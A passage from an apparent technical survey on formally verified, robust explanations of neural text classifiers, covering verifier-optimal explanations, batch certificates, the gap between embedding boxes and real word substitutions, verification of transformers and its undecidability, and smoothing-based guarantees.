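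They therefore proposed *verifier-optimal* explanations, which divide the features into three groups: those the verifier has proved irrelevant ($R$), those for which it finds a counterexample ($C$) and those it can't decide ($U$). Let $v(A)$ be the verifier's answer when the features in $A$ are free, with 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for neither. The definition requires that

$$v(R) = 1, \quad \text{and } v(R \cup \{j\}) \ne 1 \text{ for every other feature } j$$

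$$v(R \cup U) = 0$$

$$v(R \cup U \cup \{i\}) = -1 \text{ for every } i \in C$$

The explanation consists of $C$ and $U$ together. The verifier has proved that the prediction holds when both are fixed and only $R$ is free. With a complete verifier, $U$ is empty and the definition reduces to irreducibility.

The important change is that undecided features stay free while the program tests the rest. This enlarges the region, and a larger region makes counterexamples easier to find. To see the effect on the film review, suppose the verifier can prove robustness only when the largest drop is at most 4, and finds a counterexample only when it is at least 6. In between, it runs out of time. The two methods then proceed as follows:

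| Word tested | Standard: drop | Standard: result | New definition: drop | New definition: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 3.0 | irrelevant | 3.0 | irrelevant |
| moving | 5.0 | undecided, so fixed | 5.0 | undecided, stays free |
| funny | 5.0 | undecided, so fixed | 7.0 | counterexample |
| film | 3.2 | irrelevant | 5.2 | undecided, stays free |

The standard search returns {moving, funny} and no counterexamples. The new one returns {moving, funny, film} and a counterexample for "funny". De Palma and colleagues regard features like "funny" as clearly decisive and the undecided ones as less important. This example calls for caution about that reading, because "moving" and "funny" play exactly the same role in the classifier and only the order puts them in different groups. The label can even flip without "funny", because the other three words can lower the margin by 5.2, more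 than the available 4.5. The verifier didn't find that counterexample.

The result also breaks the first condition of the definition. The verifier could have proved "film" irrelevant alongside "brilliant", since together they lower the margin by only 3.2. De Palma and colleagues claim that their algorithm always meets the definition, but their own worked example seems to break the same condition. The algorithm puts the feature x₈ in the counterexample group, although the verifier can prove robustness when x₈ joins the irrelevant features. This doesn't affect robustness in either case, and a final pass that keeps the undecided features fixed and tests the others again would free x₈.

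The experiments show how much the change helps in practice. Each query had a limit of 60 seconds.

| Network and images | Definition | Fixed features | With counterexample | Undecided | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 ReLUs, ten MNIST images | standard | 247.8 | 0 | 247.8 | 45 min |
| | new | 254.7 | 160.3 | 94.4 | 10 min |
| 230,000 ReLUs, three MNIST images | standard | 452.0 | 0 | 452.0 | 3 h 59 min |
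| | new | 456.7 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 74 min |
| 230,000 ReLUs, three CIFAR-10 images | standard | 730.7 | 0 | 730.7 | 7 h 5 min |
| | new | 733.3 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 1 h 49 min |

The new explanations are at most 3 per cent larger and take about a quarter of the time to compute. But three images are a very small sample, and an explanation that covers 58 per cent of a handwritten digit is hard to read. These networks had also been trained in a way that makes robustness easier to prove. It would probably be harder to prove for ordinary networks of the same size.

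Part of the speed comes from the search program, FaVeX. Consecutive queries differ by only one feature, so FaVeX reuses the case splits from the previous query. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to being one in the previous query, and changes only the new feature. On small networks with 20 to 100 ReLUs, these and other changes made it up to 16 times faster than binary search. Reusing the splits gave no benefit on the large networks, where a split that helps one query rarely helps the next.

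The three groups depend on the verifier and its time limit, as well as on the network. Using a faster computer or checking the features in a different order could move a feature out of the undecided group. On CIFAR-10, the VeriX+ order gave 522 features with counterexamples, compared with 467 for one of FaVeX's own orders. Reproducing such an explanation would require knowing all these settings, though the proof of robustness holds regardless.

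De Palma and colleagues didn't test on text, and they warn that it may require substantial changes because it is discrete. This difficulty arises when words can be replaced only with other actual words. If the replacements can be any vectors in a box, as in 2021, the definition works unchanged, provided the program treats each word as one feature.

### Freeing a whole batch

*FAME* (2026) avoids the fixed order by looking for a large batch of features that it can free at once. It can't free every feature that passes an individual check. In the film review, for example, any one of the four words can vary alone without changing the label, but varying all four together can change it.

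FAME's *batch certificate* solves this with linear relaxation. The relaxation gives a linear lower bound on the margin that is valid when all the candidate features vary together. Let $b$ be the value of this bound at the original input, and $d_i$ the most that feature $i$ can lower it. For any batch $A$ of freed features,

$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; b - \sum_{i \in A} d_i$$

If the right-hand side is above zero, the whole batch can be free. With more than two classes, it must be above zero for each rival class. The drops now add, even though the network isn't additive, because they come from the linear bound. Interactions between features make the bound looser, but it remains valid.

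Finding the best batch is a knapsack problem, with one weight limit for each rival class. For two classes and equal costs, sorting the features by $d_i$ solves it.

With a loose bound, the certificate frees too few words. Suppose the relaxation for the film review gives a $b$ of 4.0 instead of the true margin of 4.5, and drops of 3.2, 2.1, 2.1 and 0.3. The certificate can free "film" and "moving", for a total of 2.4, but adding "funny" would bring the total to 4.5, which exceeds $b$. An exact verifier could free all three. FAME therefore repeats the calculation over smaller regions, where the linear bounds fit the network more closely.

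An explanation found this way can still be shorter than one from VeriX+, because VeriX+ returns an irreducible explanation that depends on the order in which it checks features and may be far from the smallest. But loose bounds can also leave unnecessary features in FAME's explanations, so FAME has no general advantage in size.

These explanations are also robust, but they are irreducible only relative to what the linear bounds can prove. A slower pass with a complete verifier could remove any unnecessary features that remain. For text in nearest-neighbour boxes, $d_i$ is easy to compute because each coordinate of the word moves to the worse end of its range. The knapsack can also include a cost for each word, which the one-pass methods ignore. This would restore part of the 2021 definition, although the explanation would have the lowest cost only according to the bound.

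### Networks that are easier to explain

Another option is to change the network instead of the guarantee. In a neural additive model, which has a separate small network for each feature, freeing features in order from least to most harmful yields a smallest explanation. In 2026 Bassan and colleagues showed that once the features are sorted, the number of further queries is only logarithmic in the number of features.

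A single cutoff in the order separates the numbers of features that can be free from those that are too many, so a program can find it by binary search. If the prediction holds when the first 500 features are free, it also holds when only the first 499 are, and if it fails for the first 500, it also fails for the first 501. The program tests the middle of the list, discards one half and repeats. With 1,000 features, this takes about ten queries.

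Sorting the features also requires computation, because the program needs bounds on the worst drop for each one. A query to a feature's small network can halve the remaining uncertainty. If a drop is between 0 and 4, ten queries narrow it to within 0.004, and the program can stop earlier if the order is already clear. Each query involves only one feature, and the queries can run in parallel. Their number still grows in proportion to the number of features, which is presumably why Refaeli and colleagues say the method needs a linear number of queries overall.

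This is the only method here that keeps both robustness and the smallest size, at least for equal costs, but it restricts the choice of classifier. In an additive text model, each word position would have its own small network, so "not" would have the same effect whatever word came next. If "not" lowered the score of "not good", it would lower the score of "not bad" by the same amount.

Letting some of the small networks read several words would fix this, but finding a smallest explanation then becomes hard again. Refaeli and colleagues get around the problem with a stricter test, which treats each small network as if it had its own copy of every freed word. For a positive prediction, let $f_T$ be the small network that reads the words in $T$, and let $U$ be the freed words among them. The largest loss it can cause is

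$$\Delta_T(U) = f_T(x_T) - \min_{z} f_T(z)$$

where $z$ ranges over the permitted changes to the words in $U$. An explanation passes if the losses of all the small networks add up to no more than the score. Once a program knows every $\Delta_T(U)$, it can find the smallest explanation that passes by solving one integer program, with no further queries to the verifier.

A 25-word text has 24 pairs of neighbouring words, with a network for each pair. Either word or both may be free, so the verifier has to bound three losses for each pair, or 72 in total. It may not find their exact values, so Refaeli and colleagues solve the integer program twice, once with the lower bounds on the losses and once with the upper bounds. The solution with the upper bounds is always safe. If both solutions have the same size, no shorter explanation passes the test.

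Across nine benchmarks, they report smaller explanations than the usual one-pass search finds and much better accuracy than purely additive models. However, the method can't explain an existing network of another kind, so using it on text would require training a new classifier with this structure. A classifier that used pairs of neighbouring words would also miss the connection between "not" and "bad" in "not a bad film", because the two words aren't adjacent. Small networks that take longer phrases as input could capture it, but the number of losses to bound grows quickly, from three for a pair of words to 31 for five words and 1,023 for ten.

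## Proofs about vectors and changes to real words

All the methods so far prove statements about vectors, but a user usually wants to know what happens when somebody rewords a text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the *embedding gap*. Strictly, the term means that most vectors in a verified region match no text, but they also use it for other discrepancies that an embedding introduces, such as placing sentences with different meanings close together.

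### A square around two words

Suppose each word has two coordinates, with "moving" at (0, 1) and its only permitted replacement, "touching", at (1, 0). The smallest box around the two is a square that also has corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1), which may match no word in the vocabulary.

Suppose every other word is fixed and the margin is $x + y - 0.5$. Both words give a margin of 0.5, so replacing "moving" with "touching" doesn't change the label. But the margin at (0, 0) is −0.5. The verifier returns that corner as a counterexample, so the explanation has to include "moving", even though no real replacement can flip the label.

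A tighter shape would solve the problem here, because $x + y$ is always 1 on the line between the two words. But a tighter shape doesn't help if the margin is $|x - y| - 0.5$, which two ReLU units can compute. Both words again give 0.5, but the point halfway between them gives −0.5. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) describe the same difficulty on a larger scale, where a small patch of vectors that match no word can stop a verified region from growing to cover safe replacements.

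A box can also contain real words that aren't on the list, and the guarantee then covers them too. If a word at (0, 0) has its two nearest neighbours at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a word at (0.9, 0.9) is inside the box even though it is farther away than either.

### Explanations that are longer than necessary

Let $\mathcal{D}_E(t)$ be the finite set of texts that keep the words in $E$ and use only listed words everywhere else. Every such text is a point in the region that the verifier checks:

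$$\mathcal{D}_E(t) \subseteq \mathcal{B}_E(t)$$

A proof over the boxes therefore covers every listed replacement, in every combination. But the prediction can stay the same for all those combinations and still change elsewhere in the boxes, as the square shows. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska prove the same one-way relationship for balls.

Any explanation that is robust for the boxes is therefore also robust for the listed words, so the smallest explanation for the listed words is no larger than the smallest one for the boxes. For "brilliant moving funny film", the smallest explanation over the boxes was {brilliant}. If the real replacements for all four words could lower the margin of 4.5 by at most 4.2, the smallest explanation for the listed words would be the empty set.

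So an explanation that is robust over the boxes is also robust for the listed words, but one that is optimal or irreducible over the boxes may not be for those words. Similarly, if the bias test finds no bias over the boxes, there is none for the listed replacements, but any bias it does find may depend on a vector that isn't a word.

One alternative is to run the classifier on every text that the replacements can produce. With 15 replacements for each of four freed words, there are only 50,625 texts. With ten freed words there are about $5.8 \times 10^{11}$, and a program that checks a million texts per second would need almost a week for one query. Short explanations are the most useful, but they are also the hardest to check this way because they leave most of the words free.

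An exact solver could avoid trying every text. Let $z_{iv}$ be 1 if listed word $v$ takes position $i$ and 0 otherwise. The constraints

$$\sum_v z_{iv} = 1, \qquad x'_i = \sum_v z_{iv}\,\mathcal{E}(v), \qquad z_{iv} \in \{0,1\}$$

then restrict each freed word to its list. Ten freed words add 150 switches to those that already represent the ReLU units. The solver can often rule out many combinations at once, though the worst case is still exponential.

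Sometimes a simpler check is enough. A program can take the verifier's counterexample, replace each freed word's vector with the nearest listed word, and run the network on the resulting text. If the label flips, the counterexample also holds for real words. For the four-word review, one such counterexample would show that the empty set isn't robust to changes to real words, so {brilliant} would be a smallest explanation for real words too.

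### Which words count as neighbours

Even an exact check depends on the list of replacements. Many embeddings are learned from the contexts in which words occur, and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that words like "good" and "bad", which share many contexts, often end up close together. If "bad" is a permitted replacement for "good", the classifier *should* change its label, and a network that doesn't is robust only because it misclassifies one of the two texts.

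La Malfa and colleagues reduced this risk in the optimal-explanation experiments by training the embeddings from scratch on the sentiment task. They considered closeness in these embeddings a better proxy for similarity of meaning for this task than closeness in embeddings built from word counts. They used very short vectors, citing earlier evidence that compact embeddings are good enough for simple tasks such as sentiment analysis.

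The choice is sensible, but it makes the test somewhat circular. Training gives words similar vectors because they have similar effects on the label, and the verifier then checks whether swapping those words changes the label. If "brilliant" and "superb" have almost the same vector, swapping them can hardly change the network's output. Some of the robustness therefore comes from the choice of neighbours.

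The choice of allowed replacements also changes what an explanation means. If a classifier judged sentiment perfectly and the replacements never altered a text's sentiment, no permitted change could flip a label, so every explanation would be empty. With such replacements, a word appears in an explanation only if the classifier reacts to a difference that shouldn't matter. If the list included antonyms, the same perfect classifier would have explanations full of words of praise or blame.

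Many of the 2021 explanations fixed several words, so some permitted changes flipped labels. However, vectors between the neighbours, rather than the neighbours themselves, may have caused the flips. Even if testing the actual neighbours settled this, people would still have to judge whether the neighbours were reasonable replacements, because a word can share another's sentiment but have a completely different meaning.

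### Changes that don't fit into boxes

The 2021 definition gives a text a fixed number of positions, and each position has its own perturbation set. This makes many ordinary edits impossible to express, as these changes to "this film is not very good" illustrate:

| Change | Result | Why the definition can't express it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | "this film is really not very good" | "not", "very" and "good" all move one position to the right |
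| Deletion | "this film is not good" | "good" moves one position to the left |
| Reordering | "very good this film is not" | positions have to exchange words, but boxes vary independently |
| Paraphrase | "a disappointing thriller" | the number of words and the structure both change |

Allowing "very" to become a filler word only approximates deleting it, because "good" stays in the sixth position, whereas deletion moves it to the fifth. The network may have different weights for the two positions, so a proof for one case may not hold for the other.

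Letting two neighbouring words swap places raises a different problem, because the box at each position would have to contain both words. The boxes would then also allow either word to appear twice, so the verifier might reject an explanation because of a text that isn't a reordering.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska give a similar example for paraphrase. A classifier may be robust around "the movie was good" and therefore also handle "the film was nice", but this doesn't show whether it handles "an enjoyable thriller". They argue that such gaps matter because unusual words and constructions, taken together, are common in natural language.

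In principle, verifiers can handle more than substitutions. Casadio and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Welbl and colleagues that checks whether deleting words makes a model more confident, and a 2021 method by Zhang and colleagues that certifies recurrent networks against programmable edits to a text. An explainer could use queries of this kind, but it would need a new definition of keeping a word fixed.

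### Testing rules of language

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, who both co-authored the 2021 explanation method, propose *semantic robustness* as an alternative. It starts with a linguistic rule that turns a text $s$ into a set of new texts $S'$. The rule may add, remove or replace words, and it may change the correct label. For example, negation turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "a bad film". An idealised judge, called an oracle, rejects any result that no longer suits the task, such as a recipe in a collection of film reviews.

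Let $p$ be the model's ordinary performance, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, and $p'$ its performance on the new texts. The model is semantically robust to the rule, with tolerance $\tau$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim S'}[p'] \ge p - \tau$$

If $p$ is 0.9 and $\tau$ is 0.05, the average on the new texts must be at least 0.85. Unlike the 2021 guarantee, this requires the model to give the *correct* answer, which may not be the original one, and to do so only on average. A high score therefore still allows exceptions, as high precision does for an anchor.

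To measure it, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used templates with known labels, such as "This [category] movie is not [very] [bad]", which is positive. They tested small networks that read 25 words and classified about 90 per cent of ordinary SST reviews correctly. The table shows the average percentage accuracy on the templates for ordinary networks and for networks trained with interval bounds to keep their predictions constant within a distance of ε.

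| Phenomenon | Training | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | ordinary | 40.3 | 37.5 |
| | ε = 0.001 | 38.5 | 49.5 |
| | ε = 0.01 | 42.5 | 47.2 |
| Mixed sentiment | ordinary | 47.1 | 47.6 |
| | ε = 0.001 | 29.2 | 54.0 |
| | ε = 0.01 | 28.2 | 44.9 |

Ordinary networks were less accurate than random guessing on negation. This makes the misreading of "not nearly as dreadful as expected" in the 2021 experiments seem less like an isolated error. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska conclude that robust training gives comparable or worse results on phenomena like negation.

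The figures are more mixed than that. Robust training significantly raised the convolutional networks' accuracy on negation, by about ten percentage points in a statistical comparison, while the fully connected networks became much worse at mixed sentiment. The radii were also tiny, at most 0.3 per cent of the diameter of the embedding space, so the training may have changed little about how the networks treat real substitutions. The scores also depend heavily on the test, as the ordinary fully connected networks scored 63 per cent instead of 40 on sentences with negation from an existing collection. The experiment supports the modest claim that robustness to small changes doesn't reliably bring an understanding of negation.

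Adding examples of negation to the training data raised recurrent networks' scores on the templates from 48 to 64 per cent. Fully connected and convolutional networks, the two types that the 2021 explanation method could handle, barely improved.

### Regions built from edited sentences

Casadio and colleagues still proved results about regions of vectors, but built the regions differently. They used a language model to turn each whole sentence into a single vector, so that inserting or deleting a word produces another vector of the same length. To build a region, they edited a sentence in several ways, embedded all the versions and drew a box around the resulting vectors.

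The experiments covered two tasks in which an error could do harm. One was recognising people who ask a chatbot whether it is human, with 6,800 example sentences, and the other was recognising medical questions, with 2,917. The classifier was a small fully connected network that took 30 numbers per sentence as input and had a test accuracy of about 94 per cent on both tasks.

Some edits imitated typing errors, such as "Are you a robt?". Others repeated, deleted or reordered words, or changed verb tenses. For medical questions, Polyjuice, a program based on a language model, rewrote whole sentences.

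Casadio and colleagues report two percentages for each kind of region. *Verifiability* is the share of regions for which a verifier can prove that the prediction holds throughout the region. *Generalisability* is the share of newly edited sentences whose vectors fall inside any of the regions. Their verifiers included ERAN, which was incomplete as they used it, and Marabou, which is complete.

| Region | Task | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | New sentences inside |
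|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | robot | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| | medical | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | robot | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| | medical | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Box around word edits | robot | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Box around rewritten sentences | medical | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes had the best verification results but were almost useless. For medical questions, they contained only ten of the 11,209 new sentences. Larger cubes contained many more sentences but were much harder to verify.

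Boxes around edited sentences did better on both measures than the larger cubes. A box can be long in the directions that real edits move a sentence and narrow in the others. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the average box around rewritten medical questions had about 200 times the volume of the corresponding cube.

Casadio and colleagues also rotate the axes to fit the data before they draw a box. In the two-word example, a 45-degree rotation would shrink the square to the line between "moving" and "touching" and remove both empty corners. Rotation could also work for the word boxes of 2021, because an explainer can fold a separate rotation for each word into the first layer of the network.

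Training the network to resist attacks within these regions helped too. Marabou could then verify 45 per cent of the word-edit boxes for the robot questions and 82 per cent of the boxes around rewritten medical questions. Another verifier, α,β-CROWN, verified 88 per cent of the medical boxes. Marabou is complete, so it presumably ran out of time on some of the boxes that only α,β-CROWN verified.

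The last column of the table counts sentences in all the regions, including those that no verifier could prove. For the robot questions, Marabou proved fewer than one word-edit box in eight before the extra training, so the share of new sentences with a guarantee may be far below 47.67 per cent. The new sentences also came from edits to the same original sentences, using many of the same kinds of edit, so questions that people phrase independently could easily fall outside the regions.

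### When an edit changes the meaning

These regions are appropriate only if the edits preserve the label. Casadio and colleagues asked two people to check 290 pairs of original and edited sentences. The annotators judged that the label was still correct for 85 to 98 per cent of the edits made by simple rules, depending on the task and the annotator. For sentences rephrased by the language model Vicuna, the range was 70 to 88 per cent. These figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed about which edits had changed the label.

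If one rephrasing in five has the wrong label, and the errors are independent, 67 per cent of boxes built from five rephrasings contain at least one mislabelled sentence. A verifier may still prove that the prediction is constant over such a box, but this also proves that the classifier will get that sentence wrong.

To measure this problem, Casadio and colleagues define the *embedding error* of regions $S_1, \dots, S_l$ as the share that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class:

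$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathbb{I}[V \cap S_i \ne \emptyset]$$

Here $V$ contains the vectors of known sentences from the other class, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The measure only counts sentences in $V$, so the true share may be higher. How much such an error matters depends on the task. For example, a chatbot may break the law if it doesn't say it is a machine when asked, while saying so unnecessarily is a nuisance.

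Casadio and colleagues also tried filtering out edits whose vectors pointed in a very different direction from the original sentence's. The filter kept 67 per cent of Vicuna's rephrasings of the robot questions with one embedding and 82 per cent with another. If an embedding wrongly places an edit with a different meaning close to the original, the filter will keep it, so the filter cannot replace human judgement.

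### Fixed words in edited sentences

La Malfa and colleagues state that their explanations also work with sentence-level embeddings, without further extensions. The optimisation carries over, but a vector for a whole sentence has no coordinates that belong to a single word such as "brilliant", so a program can't keep that word fixed by holding part of the vector constant.

One solution would be to fix words in the text instead. A program could generate a large list of edited sentences once. To test an explanation, it would select the edits that keep the explanation's words, draw a box around their vectors and run the verifier on that box. Adding a word to the explanation never adds edits to the selection, so the box never grows. A robust explanation would therefore stay robust when more words are fixed, which the one-pass search and branch and bound both require.

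The program would also need a definition of "keeping" a word. "The film is good, not dull" and "the film is dull, not good" contain the same words. If edits may reorder words, keeping every word doesn't guarantee the label, and a text may have no robust explanation. Insertions cause the same problem, because "not brilliant" still contains "brilliant". The program could exclude edits that change the meaning, but it would then need a reliable way to recognise them.

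## Transformers and large language models

The 2021 method explained fully connected and convolutional networks, but most current language models are *transformers*, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Transformers can also classify text, and the same definition of a robust explanation and the same search algorithms apply to them. The obstacle is answering the robustness query, because a transformer is much harder to verify than a ReLU network.

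### Products of two changing numbers

A transformer passes a text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains a step called *attention*, in which every position draws on every other. The network turns the vector at each position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

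where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a key. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well query $i$ matches key $j$. The middle formula, *softmax*, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output $o_i$ is the weighted average of the values.

A ReLU layer multiplies its inputs by constants, whereas attention multiplies together numbers that both depend on the input. If $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1, a standard linear upper bound on their product is $xy \le x - y + 1$. At $x = 1$ and $y = -1$, the product is −1 but the bound is 3, an error of 4. In general, the largest error of such a bound is the product of the two ranges' widths, so doubling both ranges quadruples it. The linear upper bound on a ReLU with inputs from −1 to 1 is off by at most 0.5, and doubling the range only doubles that error.

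Interval bounds lose precision on softmax in another way, because the same score appears in the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a position attends to two words whose scores both lie between −1 and 1. Dividing the largest numerator, 2.72, by the smallest denominator, 0.74, gives an upper bound of 3.69 on the attention weight, although its true maximum is about 0.88.

The problem quickly spreads to more attention scores. A 25-word text has 625 scores per attention step. If one word is free, only one first-layer score multiplies two changing vectors, the word's own query and key. If 20 words are free, 400 scores do. The first layer then mixes the free words into every position, so from the second layer onwards all 625 scores can have two changing factors, even if only one word was free.

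### From three layers to TinyBERT

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented what they believed was the first verification method for transformers. It uses linear relaxation, with bounds like the one above for products. They tested it on sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, trained on SST and Yelp reviews. They simplified the networks' normalisation step to make the bounds tighter.

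The table gives average straight-line distances for ten texts per test. The "nearest flip" is the closest real word that changes the label when it replaces one word of the text.

| Reviews | Layers | Nearest flip | Guaranteed radius, one word free | Guaranteed radius, two words free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 0.290 |
| | 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 0.078 |
| | 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
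| SST | 1 | 0.658 | 0.454 | 0.229 |
| | 2 | 0.628 | 0.315 | 0.149 |
| | 3 | 0.590 | 0.173 | 0.083 |

On Yelp, the guaranteed radius for one word fell to about a seventh of its size when the network went from one layer to three, while the distance to the nearest change that flipped the prediction stayed about the same. This suggests that the proofs became looser rather than that the networks became much more fragile, although vectors between real words may also have become more likely to flip the prediction. Plain interval bounds gave an average radius of less than a billionth at three layers, which is too small to be useful.

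Freeing a second word roughly halved the radius. Some of that drop is unavoidable because changing two words can change the output more than changing one, and the two-word tests also used shorter texts. But an explainer has to free more than two words. To prove a five-word explanation of a 25-word review, for example, a verifier has to free the other 20 at once. Shi and colleagues' method also saves time by expressing its bounds in terms of only the freed words, which it assumes are few, so it saves less time as more words are freed.

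Shi and colleagues also ranked words by their guaranteed radius. The words they ranked least important on SST were almost neutral, averaging 0.01 on a sentiment scale from 0 to 2, while those ranked least important by a gradient-based method averaged 0.40. However, their ranking considers only one word at a time, as does La Malfa and colleagues' ranking by safe radius.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) trained a one-layer transformer to be certifiably robust to synonym substitution. In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues published DeepT, another incomplete verifier for transformers. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) attempted exact verification by replacing softmax with *sparsemax*, which is piecewise linear, but described the result as "merely an interim solution" because products of variables remained an obstacle.

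*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves the bound on products. The earlier bound, $x - y + 1$, and its mirror image, $-x + y + 1$, are both valid, and so is any weighted average of the two. Weighting them equally gives $xy \le 1$, which reduces the largest error from 4 to 2. The paper's program, BuFFeT, chooses separate weights for each product and keeps adjusting them all until it proves that the margin is above zero or runs out of attempts.

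Liu and colleagues tested ten sentiment classifiers. Eight had one, two, three or six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model based on BERT. The new bounds barely helped with one layer, but they increased the largest radius that could be verified by up to 3.6 times with six layers and by up to about 2.7 times with TinyBERT.

These are the best cases, and in every test only one word was free. The only comparison was with the method of Shi and colleagues, so it doesn't establish which current verifier is best. The results are given as radii, but someone planning an explanation search would need to know the share of reviews that can be certified at a given radius. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) describes substantial progress on ordinary feedforward networks but considers transformers largely out of reach for practical verification.

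### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Some questions about transformers are *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case, so better bounds can't help. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies one of the simplest, which is whether a given transformer outputs 1 for at least one text.

Their proof encodes a tiling puzzle as a transformer. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles can fill a triangle of some size, given rules about which tiles may be neighbours. The input text lists the tiles row by row, and a four-layer transformer outputs 1 exactly when they follow the rules. The triangle can be any size, and no algorithm can tell for every set of rules whether a solution exists. So no algorithm can tell for every such transformer whether any input makes it output 1.

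These transformers use *hard attention*, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions, and their position numbers have no upper limit. Sälzer and colleagues also found restrictions that make the question decidable. NEXPTIME, which appears in the table, is like NP except that proofs may be exponentially long.

| Restriction | Decidable? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | – |
| Precision grows with the logarithm of the text length | no | – |
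| At most $n$ words | yes | NP-complete, if measured against $n$ itself |
| At most $n$ words | yes | NEXPTIME-complete, if measured against the number of digits in $n$ |
| Fixed number of bits, repeating position codes | yes | in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits, any position codes | yes | NEXPTIME-hard |

If a network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, each number can take only finitely many values. A very long text must therefore contain stretches that can be cut without changing the output, so it is enough to check texts up to some exponentially large length.

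Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the undecidability extends to softmax. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) reports that a later proof by Sälzer and colleagues settles this for two-layer softmax transformers on texts of unlimited length, while the one-layer case remains open. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, showed that softmax transformers can carry out any computation if they write out intermediate steps before they answer. General questions about the answers of such models are therefore as hard as questions about arbitrary computer programs.

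Finding the 2021 explanations is still decidable for transformers when each freed word comes from a finite list, because a text of fixed length then has finitely many versions and a program could in principle run them all. The robustness query is then in coNP, as it is for feedforward networks. Boxes of vectors are harder to handle because exact softmax involves exponentials, which the linear arithmetic of a complete ReLU verifier can't express.

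Undecidability matters for explanations that allow unlimited insertions. Sälzer and colleagues give the example of a spam filter and ask for the smallest set of suspicious keywords such that the filter rejects every text containing all of them. The rest of the text can be anything, of any length. Such an explanation would be more useful than one that covers only substitutions, but no algorithm can find it for every transformer of the kind they studied. Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable, though the search may still take far too long. An incomplete method could also succeed on particular transformers.

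### Models built to be checked

Some researchers change the transformer to make proofs easier. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) does this for *circuits*, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. One task is to close a quotation with the same type of mark, single or double, that opened it.

In a model with about 8,000 parameters, a solver could check the circuit directly. This was impractical at the scale of the language model GPT-2, whose smallest version has 144 attention heads (separate attention calculations). Somani therefore replaced softmax with sparsemax, removed the normalisation steps and substituted a short program for an attention head. The program picks positions by a fixed rule, so for any given prompt there are no changing queries and keys to multiply.

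The resulting circuit has three connections. Somani proved that, over a list of 1,280 prompts, the circuit always chooses the right mark, irrelevant changes to the prompt don't affect the choice, and each connection is needed for some prompts. A fourth proof covers small changes to the vector just before the final output. The checks took 67 seconds in total.

Attempts to find a small circuit in the model without rebuilding it were less successful. A quotation circuit with 17 connections failed on one of 512 new prompts, and a similar circuit for brackets was exact only when it included all 144 heads. The rebuilt model has other ways to close a quotation. Without the two heads that Somani first selected, it still made the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

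A proof about a circuit shows how part of a network handles a list of prompts, but unlike a robust explanation, it doesn't show which words of a particular prompt are enough to determine the output. The proof about small changes doesn't show this either, because those changes affect an internal vector rather than words. Only a linear step remains after that vector, so a simple formula gives the worst case, as for a perceptron.

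Replacing the whole transformer with a program is a more radical option. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) use C-RASP, a small programming language designed to capture what transformers can learn. C-RASP programs count symbols and compare the counts, which lets them check, for example, that every bracket in a text has a partner. Jiang and colleagues learn such programs from examples and translate them into a form that existing checkers can handle. The checkers can prove that two programs accept the same texts, whatever their length. Learning and checking took at most 300 seconds per benchmark. However, general questions about C-RASP programs are also undecidable, so a checker won't always succeed.

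Explaining a program like this can be easy. Suppose a program accepts a text if it contains more a's than b's, and the text has 20 a's and 5 b's. Fixing 13 a's is enough, because the other 12 positions can then hold at most 12 b's. Fixing 12 a's isn't enough, so the smallest explanation has size 13. But this explains only the program, which Jiang and colleagues learn from examples of the task. It would also explain a trained transformer only if someone proved that the program and the transformer agree on all the permitted texts.

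### Guarantees from random masking

A method that gives a statistical guarantee only has to run the model, so it doesn't need bounds on attention. It relies on *smoothing*, which replaces a classifier's answer with its most common answer over many random variants of the input. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* credits Xue and colleagues (2023) with using smoothing for explanations.

A simple version for words works as follows. Let $f$ be a classifier with two classes that accepts texts in which a placeholder hides some of the words. The smoothed classifier $g$ keeps each visible word with probability $\lambda$, hides the rest and runs $f$. Let $p_c(E)$ be the probability that $f$ returns class $c$ when only the words in $E$ were visible to begin with. If

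$$p_c(E) - \left(1 - (1-\lambda)^r\right) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

then $g$ returns $c$ for $E$ and continues to do so when any $r$ or fewer other words are revealed as well. The selected words are then *stable* up to $r$ additions.

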